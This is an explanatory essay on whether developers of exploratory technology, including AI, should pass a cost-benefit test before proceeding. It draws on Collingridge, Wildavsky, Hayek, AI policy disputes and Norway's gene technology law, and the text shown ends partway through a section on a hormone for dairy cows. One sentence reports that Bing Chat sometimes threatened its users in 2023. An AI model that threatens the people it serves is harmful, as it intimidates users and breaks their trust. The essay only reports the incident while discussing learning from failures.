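# Cost-benefit tests and the approval of early-stage, exploratory technology

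## What a cost-benefit test asks, and at which stage it can be asked

A cost-benefit test requires evidence that an activity's expected benefits exceed its expected costs, including harms, before the activity may proceed. Governments have long applied such tests to their own regulations and public works. People disagree about whether the test also suits new technology, most sharply when the technology is at the exploratory stage of development and nobody yet knows what it will do or what people will use it for. This dispute has arisen over drugs, chemicals and genetic research, and now over artificial intelligence (AI) models.

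The best-known version of the test applies to regulators rather than developers. In 1981 President Reagan barred US federal agencies, as far as the law allowed, from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026) compares that order with President Clinton's softer one of 1993, under which agencies must also consider effects that are hard to quantify. Under Reagan's rule, the burden of proof falls on the official who wants to restrict something, so the restriction fails if the evidence is insufficient. If a developer had to pass the same test, the burden would fall on the developer, and the technology could not go ahead until there was enough evidence that its benefits exceeded its costs.

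### How the calculation works

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for US agencies, divides the analysis into nine steps. An agency describes the problem, fixes a baseline (its best estimate of what would happen without the action), chooses a time horizon, and lists the alternatives and their consequences. It then quantifies those consequences, in money where it can, and discounts the later ones, which means counting a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar today. Finally, it describes whatever it could not quantify and states how uncertain the result is. The primer condenses 2003 guidance, which the White House budget office replaced in 2023 and then, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, reinstated in February 2025.

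Net benefit = Σ (p × v) / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and, for each effect, p is its probability, v is its value compared with the baseline (negative for a cost), and t is the number of years until it occurs. The activity passes if the sum is above zero.

A hypothetical company wants to sell a group of hospitals a coating that keeps bacteria off door handles. Trials suggest that it will prevent 400 infections a year for five years, and each infection costs $5,000. The coating costs $3 million to apply and $0.5 million a year to maintain. There is also a 10% chance that it degrades and the hospitals have to strip it off in year five, for $10 million. Preventing the infections saves $2 million a year, or $1.5 million after upkeep, which comes to about $6.7 million over five years when discounted at 4%. After subtracting the $3 million and the expected cost of stripping (about $0.8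 million after discounting), the coating passes the test by roughly $2.9 million. But the result also depends on the estimate of what would have happened without the coating. If better cleaning would have prevented half of those infections anyway, the coating fails by about $1.6 million.

Eight years earlier in the same story, a chemist has noticed that a polymer repels bacteria in a dish, and she wants $40,000 for the next round of experiments.

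| Input | Before release | When the polymer is in the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Fewer infections, upkeep, possible stripping | Unknown: the polymer may end up on ships' hulls, or nowhere |
| Probabilities | 10% for degradation, from trials | No record to draw on |
| Values | $5,000 per infection | Relevant only if infections turn out to be the use |
| Baseline | Hospital cleaning over five years | Practice in an unknown industry, years ahead |
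| Discount rate | 4% | 4% |
| Cost of the next step | $3 million | $40,000 |

She has a cost but no benefit to set against it. The usual guidance does not help her, because two of its instructions conflict here. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs tells agencies to choose a time horizon long enough to include all the important effects, but also to stop where they can no longer reasonably predict. For a rule on boilers, an agency may be able to do both. For the polymer, the predictable future is perhaps the length of the next experiment, and within that period the project has only costs. Under a literal reading of the guidance, nearly all exploratory work would fail the test. The obvious solution is to count the value of what the experiment might teach (its value of information), which requires a different calculation.

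Even where data are plentiful, officials often do not let the result of a cost-benefit test decide the matter. The British finance ministry revised its appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), in February 2026. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* quotes the new text, which tells officials not to judge value for money by benefit-cost ratio thresholds and accepts that a project with a ratio below one may still be worth the money. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting money values on some health benefits of cleaner air, because it said the figures implied more certainty than was justified. McCabe, a former EPA official, objects that this leaves decision-makers with no clear way to compare costs with health benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points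 out, however, that Congress told the agency to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. A developer of early-stage technology who had to meet a strict numerical threshold would therefore face a harder rule than many governments apply to themselves, and would have much worse data.

### Three demands that people confuse

A safety test requires showing that a technology's harm is unlikely or small enough, regardless of its benefits. A benefit test requires showing that the technology does some good, whether or not anyone weighs that good against the harm. A full cost-benefit test requires assessing both harms and benefits and comparing them.

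Safety tests, tests of benefit alone, and cost-benefit tests can easily give different results. A coating that is harmless and useless passes a safety test and fails a test of benefit alone. A coating that prevents 400 infections a year but gives 300 nurses a serious allergy passes a test of benefit alone and fails most safety tests. Whether it passes a cost-benefit test depends on how someone weighs an allergy against an infection.

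Writers on regulation often conflate the three. In *Between Permission and Protection*, Larouche and Yu (2025) divide the law of innovation into a protective approach, under which an authority examines an invention's impact before anyone may market it, and a permissive one, under which inventions spread without prior examination. They describe the protective approach as requiring evidence of a positive impact on society, but the requirements in their own examples are more varied. A new medicine must meet criteria of safety, quality and efficacy, and efficacy means that the drug achieves the effect sought, which is much narrower than benefiting society. Aircraft regulation, on their account, is mainly about safety and environmental impact; nobody has to show that the flights are worth taking.

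Applying a safety test tends to involve some estimate of benefit, because whether a harm is "small enough" depends on what it is compared with. The test looks less demanding than a cost-benefit test because it does not explicitly include benefits.

### Where a gate can stand

A gate is a point in development where work stops until someone with authority lets it continue. Exposure, meaning how many people a technology can affect and how severely, usually rises from one stage to the next.

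| Stage | Who can come to harm | Possible gate |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Nobody | Decision to fund |
| Laboratory work | Researchers; outsiders if something escapes | Grant conditions, moratorium |
| Limited trial | Volunteers or selected users | Permission to start the trial |
| Release | Anyone who obtains the product | Marketing authorisation |
| Wide use | Users, and bystanders who never chose it | None, strictly: monitoring, recall, withdrawal |

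Research rarely has to pass a safety test at the laboratory stage, but recombinant DNA research did. When biologists began the first experiments in the early 1970s, some experts feared that modified organisms might spread catastrophically. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that the research came under a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, and then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules.

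The exploratory stage is defined by what people know, so it does not end at any fixed row of the table. Larouche and Yu split innovation into invention, diffusion and impact, and warn that the three need not come in that order. Smartphones were on sale to everyone before anybody could observe their effects on driving or adolescence. A general-purpose product can therefore be in wide use and still be exploratory by this definition.

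### Risk, uncertainty and the two errors

A decision-maker faces risk when they know the odds, as an insurer with records of thousands of house fires does, and uncertainty when they don't, even if they can list the possible outcomes. The formula above suits risk because it requires a probability, p, for every effect. A decision-maker can always supply one by treating probabilities as degrees of belief, as Bayesians do, but a gatekeeper needs a number that someone else can check, and an inventor's private degree of belief is hard to check.

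A gate can raise a false alarm, which stops a project worth having, or miss a harm, which lets through a project that is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 projects would do more harm than good. A reviewer with decent evidence might stop 80 of those and also 90 of the 900 good ones, which makes 20 missed harms and 90 false alarms. A reviewer with no useful evidence who stops half of everything produces 50 missed harms and 450 false alarms. Being stricter would not help the second reviewer tell good projects from harmful ones, so each missed harm avoided would add, on average, nine false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the harms are, and it may be if one of them would be a catastrophe.

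Larouche and Yu write that the protective approach gives priority to avoiding missed harms. It does not eliminate all harm. They cite an estimate of around 200,000 deaths a year in the European Union from adverse reactions to medicines, which is why the law also requires monitoring after approval. The figure does not count missed harms in the sense used here, because a drug that kills some patients may save many more.

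### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018), and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. In his example, a government could easily have changed the car's design or use in 1908, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, other technologies and whole ways of living depended on the car.

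Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve this. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge placed early decisions under ignorance, a condition worse than uncertainty in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and the step is reversible, meaning they can undo it at bearable cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that his related remedies included keeping a range of technical options open and choosing systems whose performance suffers little from error.

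Croy objects, with good reason, that easy correction costs money, and that a developer who cannot foresee smog cannot work out what monitoring for it would cost or how much monitoring is worth paying for. The advice is useful only if some prediction is possible, and Croy thinks it usually is. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports him with environmental cases. A new product often does its damage through well-understood flows of energy, materials and pollutants, so regulators can anticipate that damage without understanding everything else about the product. In principle the dilemma applies to imitative and novel products alike, but it is a problem mainly where the mechanism of harm is itself new or depends on how people will behave.

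Collingridge was writing about harms, but a cost-benefit test also has to weigh benefits, which may be easier to foresee at an early stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that the benefits of an innovation tend to be anticipated, concrete and immediate, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse and delayed. If that holds at the time of the test, an early test would lean towards approval because it would miss more of the harms than of the benefits. The pattern probably fits products close to market better than exploratory work, such as a polymer in a dish.

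### Precaution and permission

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before anyone has proven harm. Its weak form allows an authority to restrict a technology on incomplete evidence, and its strong form requires the authority to do so. Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, under which people may try new technology without prior approval and the law deals with harms afterwards. Larouche and Yu treat their permissive approach as the general rule in law and their protective approach as an exception for defined fields such as medicines. They think neither suits AI.

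Neither strong precaution nor permissionless innovation is a cost-benefit test. Strong precaution usually leads to a safety test, which critics say ignores the benefits of forgone progress. Permissionless innovation sets no test in advance. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* illustrates the difficulty of judging a new technology with an imaginary regulator who has modern scientific knowledge and must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might well refuse because of global warming, and so forgo the escape from general scarcity that industrialisation brought. Someone in the early 1800s could not have foreseen either outcome, let alone estimated its probability. The OECD prefers small pilots and periodic reviews to a single yes-or-no decision.

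### The question

Is it fair to require people who are searching for a new technology to show, before they proceed to the next stage, that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs? It seems unfair to demand evidence that nobody could have, but it also seems unfair to put strangers at risk without giving them a reason.

People disagree about whether exploratory technology should have to pass a cost-benefit test before it is approved. Some say it should not, because nobody can prove the benefits at that stage, and demanding proof would stop work whose value can only be learned by doing it. Others would require the proof before the technology can affect anyone, because those who would bear the harm have not agreed to bear it. A third group would keep the test but count what a trial would teach as a benefit, so a step with poor direct prospects may still pass. A fourth would require more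 proof as exposure grows, from almost none in the laboratory to full proof before wide use.

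## The case against demanding justification during the search

The view that developers should not have to justify a technology while they are still searching for it owes most to Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he attacked the rule he thought his opponents wanted, that no trials be allowed without guarantees against error, in a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979). If people had to know how everything would turn out, he wrote, they could never do anything new. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies usually do better to learn from errors and recover from them than to try to prevent them.

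"Trial without error" is an extremely strict safety test. Wildavsky did not object to weighing costs against benefits. He wrote, "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm,' should be the criterion of choice" (quoted in Short 1990, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*). But on the same page of his book, he said that people would never discover benefits unless they tolerated risk. The two statements are compatible if net benefit is the standard for judging a general policy of allowing trials, rather than something each developer must show before each trial. He and later writers give four main reasons for that policy.

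### Benefits that only a trial can reveal

The argument from ignorance is that people discover what a new technology is good for largely by trying it, but a cost-benefit test at the exploratory stage requires evidence of those benefits before the trial. An honest developer therefore cannot pass the test, however good the technology would have been.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the argument its most general form in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that because nobody knows who will find something valuable, or what it will be, a society has to give everyone the freedom to experiment, including the many who will do nothing useful with it. If officials allowed only experiments whose benefits they could predict, they would exclude the unforeseen discoveries that make the freedom worth having. The science writer Matt Ridley makes a similar case in *How Innovation Works* (2020),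 describing innovation as gradual trial and error whose results even the innovators rarely predict.

This argument is stronger against a demand for certainty than against a demand for reasons. A cost-benefit test weighs expected benefits, and the chemist with the polymer could at least say that hospitals and shipowners spend money on keeping surfaces clean. Investors and grant committees ask for such reasons before they fund anything. A follower of Hayek could reply that there are many investors and only one gatekeeper. Suppose ten investors decide independently, and each would turn down an unusual but valuable idea 80% of the time. The chance that all ten refuse it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, whereas a single gatekeeper with the same judgement would refuse it 80% of the time.

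The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If ten developers could each build something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Leaving the decision to many people therefore leads to more good projects and more harmful ones, which is worthwhile only where a harmful project does limited damage.

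The argument also weakens as development continues and trial results come in, as they did for the hospital coating. Not knowing a technology's costs and benefits is therefore a much stronger reason to exempt laboratory research from cost-benefit tests than to exempt products ready for sale.

### Losses that nobody sees

People injured by an approved product can complain and sue, but people who would have been cured by a rejected one never find out. If the public blames officials for the injuries but not for the missed cures, officials will reject too many products.

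Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, relies heavily on the idea that the main harm of the precautionary principle is the unseen loss of innovation in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). Ridley adds that precaution holds a new technology to a higher standard than the old one it would replace. Wildavsky had argued similarly that existing hazards keep doing harm while their replacements wait.

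An official who is blamed more for missed harms than for false alarms may stop projects that are probably worthwhile. Let B be the blame the official expects for a missed harm, F the blame for a false alarm, and p the chance that a project is harmful. An official who wants to avoid blame stops the project when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + B). With equal blame, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed harm brings nine times as much blame, the cut-off falls to 10%, and the official will stop a project that is 85% likely to be worthwhile. That is a mistake only if the blame is out of proportion to the damage. If a missed harm really is nine times as bad as a false alarm, 10% is the right cut-off.

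Harms are also not obviously easier to see than forgone benefits. Short points out that many hazards people call new had existed unnoticed until scientists found them by monitoring. He adds that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, has done little to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to appear. And rejecting a product visibly harms the company that made it, which has good reason to complain.

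Even if officials lean towards refusal, that seems to be a reason to widen the test rather than drop it. A cost-benefit test, unlike a safety test, would make officials count the people a refusal would hurt. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, writing for Econlib, fault the precautionary principle for letting regulators skip comparing a regulation's health gains with its health harms.

The argument about unseen losses also seems to conflict with the argument from ignorance. A Cato Institute paper on state AI laws defines the long-run cost of regulation as the products and innovations that never appear. It cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years, although it calls them very bullish. If nobody can foresee the benefits, it is hard to see how anybody can know that the losses are large. The best answer is probably that a venture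 fund has good reason to expect some of its hundred investments to pay off, even though it cannot tell which. That seems right, but the fund bases its expectation on a record of similar investments, and a developer could use that record in a cost-benefit test.

### Safety that comes from small failures

Wildavsky's most original argument is that preventing small failures can make a technology less safe. People cannot predict every way a new thing will fail, so they have to learn about some failures by having them, and learning from small failures does less harm than learning from large ones. If a gate prevents the small failures, the errors remain and may cause larger failures later. In his letter, Wildavsky observed that first models are rarely reliable and that engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. Proving beforehand that no harm will occur is very expensive because the developer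 has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another.

For this to work, failures have to be small and appear soon, and the people who see them have to tell others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives examples where one of these conditions did not hold. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to disregard warnings. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. This failure was small and appeared quickly, but Microsoft never published a report on its cause, so other developers could learn little from it.

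More generally, Short doubts that companies' short-term interests lead them to run trials that make everyone safer. He also warns that in tightly connected systems one failure can set off others in ways nobody can calculate, so a trial that looks small may have large effects.

Wildavsky's broadest evidence was that rich, technologically inventive societies are safer than poor ones even though they keep introducing new hazards. He inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, because some of the improvement came from public health monitoring, much of it by governments trying to prevent harm. Katzman (1988), in a sympathetic review of *Searching for Safety*, accepts the link between wealth and health on average but not at the margin, and notes that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Even if new technologies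 have made people safer overall, many individual ones may have done more harm than good.

### The price of proof

Much of the cost of proving a benefit is the same whatever the size of the company. A $2 million study takes 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales, and half that of a start-up with $4 million. An established product also has a record of use, which a new one lacks. A requirement to prove benefits therefore favours established companies and products, and some of the people most likely to try something different will give up.

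Wildavsky thought that requiring producers to guard against every risk made everyone less safe as well as less inventive. If the cost drives out small producers, a few large organisations end up taking all the risks. They are likely to respond to the unexpected in the same way, and he feared that their response would be both late and wrong.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, argues in its comments to the White House science office on AI rules that small firms cannot easily absorb the fixed costs of legal review and documentation. It cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws costs firms over $1 trillion in a decade, with small businesses paying at least $200 billion. That is roughly a fifth of the total, which is disproportionate only if small businesses do less than a fifth of the trade in question. The estimate also concerns the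 cost of complying with inconsistent laws, not the cost of proving that a product is worth having.

The premise about fixed costs is still sound, but a government can exempt small developers or pay for the studies itself. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of computing power, though they concede that both are poor proxies for danger. The cost of complying with a test is therefore a good reason to design it carefully, but it does not show that there should be no test.

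### What these writers would still restrict

None of these writers would allow everything. Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, from resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear. In his 1979 letter he wanted a balance between the two, because leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. The book sets out when he would prefer each, which comes to this in Short's account:

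| | People know what to do about the danger | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **People can predict the danger** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| **People cannot predict the danger** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

The conditions for anticipation are demanding. In the book's chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience*, Wildavsky says that people must know what will happen, when, how and how much, and must then act on what they know. Katzman says that anticipation works for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic.

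The table omits severity, which matters most in the bottom right-hand cell. A capacity to recover is no help against a danger that nobody can predict or recover from. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner 1978) acknowledged that people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. In the letter a year later, Wildavsky said he would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and would limit nuclear power if it looked set to dominate the energy industry. But it is unclear how anyone could identify the most dangerous evils if, as he insisted, people are bad at predicting which dangers are real.

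In his essay, Thierer reserves the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb. He thinks autonomous weapons meet this standard and some police uses of algorithmic profiling may. The "or" means the exception could be enormous, since cars, ladders and most medicines threaten life and limb in some way. If he meant "and", it would cover almost nothing, because few catastrophes are highly probable. In practice he seems to rely on judgement about which harms are clear enough, and people who fear AI will judge differently.

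### The argument applied to AI

A bill in the Hawaii legislature would have created an office to decide whether companies could offer new AI tools to consumers, and required developers to provide "affirmative proof of safety". Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes Wildavsky against the bill and interprets it as requiring proof that a product will never harm anyone. That overstates the bill's wording, which refers to activities that create "a substantial possible risk". But the bill would have shifted the burden of proof to developers even where the evidence of risk was speculative, so Wildavsky's objection still applies. The bill proposed a safety test, with no formal place for the article's examples of what AI might do for medicine and driving.

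Supporters of permissionless innovation also claim that developers must release AI products to learn their risks. Thierer argues that only continuing experimentation reveals how complex algorithmic systems fail and how to correct them, and that a regulator who tries to prevent harm will miss the harms nobody foresaw. He would rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law to deal with what goes wrong. ICLE similarly wants agencies to watch real deployments and write rules for the failures they observe.

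Casper and colleagues, who criticize this position, agree that researchers can't accurately predict most of AI's effects on society in a laboratory. So some risks probably become visible only in use. But this doesn't establish how many people need to use a product before its developer has learned enough, and it doesn't ensure that the developer will share what it learns, as the Bing Chat case illustrates. If society tolerates the risk in order to learn from it, a duty to report incidents seems a modest requirement.

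ICLE offers the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a model. ICLE says the law barred US regulators from issuing safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred, so that there would be enough flights to learn from. It credits the policy with enabling an industry that now includes reusable rockets and lunar landers, but the delay in passenger-safety rules probably had little to do with landers that carry no passengers. Passengers also had to give informed consent in writing, and the aviation regulator still licensed launches and enforced safety standards to protect the public. The freedom to experiment therefore applied to people who had volunteered, unlike many of the people an AI system affects.

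### Does the same ignorance excuse regulators?

Many people who oppose cost-benefit tests for developers want regulators to meet one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* reports that Wildavsky thought a safety regulation should, at a minimum, save more people than it kills. Thierer says critics of AI must prove their case with risk analysis that weighs costs against benefits. ICLE says governments should intervene only when the benefits exceed the costs, and that agencies writing AI rules should also estimate the effects on innovation.

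Yet ICLE assumes that nobody knows what AI will become. If that uncertainty prevents a developer from estimating the benefits of a new model, it also prevents a regulator from estimating the harms a new rule would prevent or the innovations it would block. One could use Wildavsky's own objection against him and argue that a government that must know how a rule will turn out can never try a new one.

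The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is largely about how much evidence governments should require before they regulate. In 2024, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. California Governor Gavin Newsom called for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed departing from existing regulation until people understood AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

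Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for decades, and that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations it did not disclose. The article's website later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Those affiliations are a reason to check the article's argument closely, but they do not make it wrong.

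Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to treat two kinds of rule differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning the deployment of certain models. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that substantive rules need careful cost-benefit analysis, and that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. But they think the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

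This division is sensible, but it lets the rules they favour pass rather easily. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI, but don't estimate it. ICLE says that safety protocols, disclosures and audits have little correlation with safety. Both sides want strong evidence for the measures they dislike and rely on judgement for the ones they favour.

ICLE has a better reply to the charge of inconsistency. It quotes two of its scholars, Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who observe that customers abandon a bad product, but a bad rule keeps the force of law and no market removes it. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before a step that is harder to reverse. But customers may keep buying a product that harms their neighbours rather than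 themselves. Rules can also have expiry dates, as ICLE itself recommends. If a rule will lapse in three years and the harm it guards against would be permanent, ICLE's argument for keeping options open favours adopting the rule.

Another possible reply is that only the regulator needs a justification, because the regulator uses force while the developer asks only to be left alone. Hayek's political philosophy supports this, since he wanted to reduce coercion as far as possible. But in *The Constitution of Liberty* he also accepted that a government might ban phosphorus matches to protect health, and said such a ban should be judged by comparing its overall cost with the gain. He warned that one of the costs, the new developments it prevents, can never be fully counted. By his own account, then, regulators cannot complete the calculation either, and he offers a presumption against such rules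 in its place.

That version of the position is consistent, because it settles which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive without assuming that regulators can predict better than developers. But it has to rest on the wrongness of coercion, since ignorance alone would excuse the regulator as much as the developer, and an objection to coercion protects only some experiments. A chemist working with her own polymer imposes nothing on anyone, and neither does a passenger who boards a rocket after reading the warnings. People who live under the flight path have not agreed to the risk, so a developer who exposes them to it owes them a justification, for much the same reason that a regulator owes one to the developer.

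## The case for requiring justification before anyone is exposed

A company that launches rockets cannot ask everyone under the flight path for consent. People who would require justification before exposure think the company instead owes those people a reason they could accept, before any harm occurs. In its most defensible form, this position does not require a chemist to justify experimenting with a new polymer in her lab. It requires justification only before a technology starts to affect people who have not volunteered, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

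Supporters disagree about what the developer must prove. Many want only a safety test. Others also want proof of benefit. They need a further argument, because the reasons for checking a technology early do not by themselves justify requiring it to be useful.

### Who has the information and who bears the loss

A developer usually knows more about a new product than anyone else and can find out more at less cost. If an authority has to prove harm before it can act, the developer may do best by not looking for harm, since any evidence it finds could take the product off the market. Requiring the developer to prove safety first gives it a reason to do the research, because it can't sell the product without that evidence.

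In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) add that AI developers often have far more resources than the authorities that monitor them, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. They also observe that jobs and growth are easier to quantify than the effects of discrimination or disinformation, which makes officials more likely to approve a technology.

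Larger fines would not always deter a company, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 million expects a profit of $10 million from a product that has a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to bystanders, and customers would gain another $15 million. The expected damage is $50 million, twice the total gain. But the company's expected loss is only 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, so it goes ahead. Compulsory insurance would stop the company, since an insurer covering the full damage would have to charge about $50 million. That works only if an insurer can estimate the 5%, and probably none can do that for a really new technology.

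The weakness of this argument is that the developer has the best information but also the strongest motive to slant it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore achieves little without independent checking. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest audits and licence renewals.

### Dependence after release

Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are plain. This has already happened with AI chatbots. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but report that many users suffered emotional distress as a result. A check before release would have spared the authority from having to choose between leaving people with a product it considered unlawful and taking away something they had come to need.

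The distress also suggests that people valued the product. If the authority had refused Replika in advance, nobody would have missed it, but only because nobody would have known what it was like. Dependence also does not always make a decision irreversible. For example, OpenAI changed its privacy notices and restored ChatGPT in Italy about a month later. Entrenchment is a good reason to assess a technology early, but it is not much help in deciding whether to assess only its harms or its benefits as well.

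### Risks that buy nothing

The argument for a benefit test comes from the cost-benefit calculation. A product that has a probability p of causing a loss L, and brings a benefit B, is worth having when B > p × L. If B is zero, the product fails this condition at any p above zero. A safety test that admits every risk below some small threshold will therefore let through useless products that a cost-benefit test would reject.

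Small risks also add up. If a thousand products each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. People might accept that risk if the products are useful, but they have no reason to accept it for useless ones. The risk is most alarming where one accident could be ruinous, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates by comparing invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn.

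In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst (2022) argue that people who debate AI policy tend to assume the systems work, and so ask only whether they are fair or open to misuse. Many systems do not do what their sellers claim. Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases, and one of the people it accused had to file for bankruptcy. Some products attempt tasks that may be impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. These failures suggest a modest remedy, which is that developers should show that a product does what they say it does, as US law has required of drug makers since 1962.

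This argument works well where a product has a stated purpose. Officials in Michigan could have run the software on old cases and counted the errors. For the polymer in the dish, B is unknown rather than zero, so the argument does not apply to the search.

### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Since 1993, Norway has had a legal benefit requirement for the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, which includes field experiments as well as sales. Under the Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993), officials could approve a release only when there was "no risk of adverse effects on health or the environment", and they had to give "considerable weight" to whether it would benefit society and was likely to promote sustainable development. Laboratories that work with these organisms generally need approval and must take safety precautions, but the Act does not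 require them to show a benefit.

The 2005 version of the Act also contains a true cost-benefit test at the research stage. Anyone seeking an exemption from the ban on cloning animals must weigh the project's benefits against the animals' suffering. This fits the case for requiring justification before exposure, because the animals are exposed as soon as the experiment starts.

For releases, the law's wording leaves open how benefit and risk combine. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (Bioteknologirådet) has described an interpretation under which a lack of benefit could be enough for refusal, while a large benefit could soften the no-harm rule. Officials have used only the first half of this interpretation. According to the board's statement *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026), they have never counted a benefit in an applicant's favour, and the law gives them little room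 to, since Norway may be stricter than the European Union (EU) but may not approve what EU rules forbid. They have once refused a product on these additional grounds alone, maize line 1507, which the EU had approved. They objected that farmers abroad grow it with a weedkiller that Norway bans.

The count of one refusal in 33 years leaves out the companies that never applied. Norway has approved only six genetically modified lines for sale under the Act, all of them carnations. The benefit requirement cannot fully explain this, since a strict safety test can evidently keep a technology out on its own. The EU's main rules rest on risk to health and the environment, yet Bioteknologirådet counts only 45 approved field trials of modified plants there between 2015 and 2022, against more than 1,000 a year in the United States.

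In the Norwegian government's *NOU 2023* (2023), an expert committee unanimously supported keeping an assessment of benefit but wanted to exempt trial releases to encourage innovation. The government proposed that exemption in March 2025 in *Endringer i genteknologiloven*. The Norwegian parliament then changed the Gene Technology Act so that officials may approve research releases without considering ethics, benefit or sustainability. For trials of human medicines, officials may not consider these factors under the Act at all.

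The change took effect in October 2025. The following March, the environment agency approved the first field trial of a genetically modified organism since the Act came into force, for a potato that resists late blight. Nobody assessed the potato's benefit. The timing suggests that the benefit requirement may have held back earlier trials, but the government's bill also proposed relaxing some of the demands for evidence on health and environmental risk, so this approval alone cannot show how much the benefit requirement mattered.

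Norway still requires the assessment before a modified organism goes on sale. That may not last, since 10 of the board's 15 members now want to abolish it. All 15 agree that if it stays, its terms need to be clearer for applicants and its evidence requirements more realistic. The EU is also making it easier to develop gene-edited plants, and Aasen (2026), in *Nye GMO-regler i EU*, writes that it is unclear when and how the new rules will apply in Norway.

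### The fourth hurdle

In the late 1980s Monsanto, Eli Lilly and other companies wanted to sell European farmers bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Veterinary medicines had to meet three criteria: safety, quality and efficacy. Critics wanted a fourth, covering social and economic effects, which became known as the fourth hurdle.

The British parliament debated a cost-benefit test for bovine somatotropin (BST) in November 1989 (Hansard, 1989). David Curry, a junior agriculture minister, said that as far as he knew, nobody had managed to formulate such a test. He argued that forecasts of BST's effect on dairy farming had few facts behind them and soon became subjective. If a product was safe, he thought the company should be free to sell it and find out whether anyone wanted it. Otherwise, he said, the industry would stop investing.

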